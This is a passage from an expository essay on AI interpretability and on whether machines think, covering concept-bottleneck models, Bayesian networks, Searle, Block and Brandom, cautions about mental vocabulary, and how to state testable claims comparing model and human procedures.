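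Steerling-8B, a recent language model from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, has a layer just before the output that uses named concepts from a library of over 33,000. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder. Users can therefore see exactly how much each concept contributed to a score, but not how the earlier layers, which are still a large neural network, decide which concepts apply. The company reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

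In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's advice no longer fits many uses of AI, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He proposes giving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. In his example, a language model reads an application for benefits and extracts facts such as income and residency. The Bayesian network then works out whether the applicant is eligible, and a language model puts the result into words. An applicant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. But if the language model misread her application, the network, though readable, would start from the wrong facts. Leonelli acknowledges that translating language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

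### The dispute over the word "thinking"

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that followed a person's procedure exactly would be thinking. Functionalists, such as Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. On this view, a machine with the right organisation can think, whatever it is made of.

Functionalists still have to say how much detail the role includes. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like a person by looking up its replies, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. If he is right, giving the same answers as a person is not enough for intelligence, and at least some of the procedure that produces them matters too.

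John Searle (1980) argued that the right procedure is not enough either. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that the replies seem to come from a native speaker. The person carries out the program without understanding a word. Some critics replied that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise everything and still not understand Chinese. The example is powerful, but it relies on our intuitions about a person following a rule book, which may be a poor guide to a system that performs billions of operations.

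Other philosophers connect thinking with reasons. Robert Brandom (1994) compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to make the same sound. The parrot responds to the right things, but it doesn't grasp that a red object is coloured, and nobody can ask it to justify its claim. An image classifier is similar to the parrot. The comparison is less clear for a language model, which can infer that a red object is coloured and offer a justification. Critics can still object that the model bears no responsibility for being wrong.

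Standards like these can easily be set too high for people to meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against comparing machines with an idealised picture of human thought. The shoppers who chose stockings partly by position gave other reasons for their choice, but nobody would conclude that they weren't thinking. A more reasonable standard would require a thinker to be able to reconsider a judgement when the reason for it fails, but not always to know what caused the judgement.

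In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against a related mistake, dismissing a machine's competence because it does not work as people do. Claude, for example, adds in an unusual way but still gets the right total. There is good reason to doubt the competence of the classifier that recognised horses by a tag, but that is because it became unreliable when the tag was missing, not because it worked differently from a person.

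Some researchers would rather avoid using mental terms for programs. Drew McDermott (1976) complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then misled themselves about what those parts did. He suggested using a meaningless name such as "G0034" instead. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan urges caution about saying that large language models "know", "believe" or "think".

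This advice is easy to follow with LIME. "The model thinks snow means wolf" can become "covering the snow lowers the probability of wolf", which is more precise and easier to check. It is harder to follow with language models. "Claude worked backwards from the hint" summarises a long account of internal features, and it lets us predict that a different hint would lead to different intermediate steps. Such language seems acceptable if the speaker can say what predictions follow from it, but misleading if listeners also infer that the model has feelings or a human kind of understanding.

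### What a testable claim must specify

The claim that a machine's thinking is "similar but not the same" as a person's is too vague to test unless researchers specify the level of comparison, the task and the measure of similarity.

For example, "ResNet-50 recognises animals much as people do" could become a testable claim about behaviour. The network and a group of people might classify the same 1,000 altered photographs, of which people get about 75% right. The claim would be that the network's errors match a person's as closely as two people's errors match each other, measured by error consistency. Results on images with conflicting shape and texture suggest that this would turn out to be false.

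"Claude adds as schoolchildren do" is a claim about procedure, so comparing correct totals cannot settle it. If Claude carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, researchers should be able to find that step and suppress it. Claude should then answer 85, as a child does who forgets to carry. If Anthropic's account is right, disrupting the path that works out the last digit should instead leave an answer close to 95 but with the wrong final digit.
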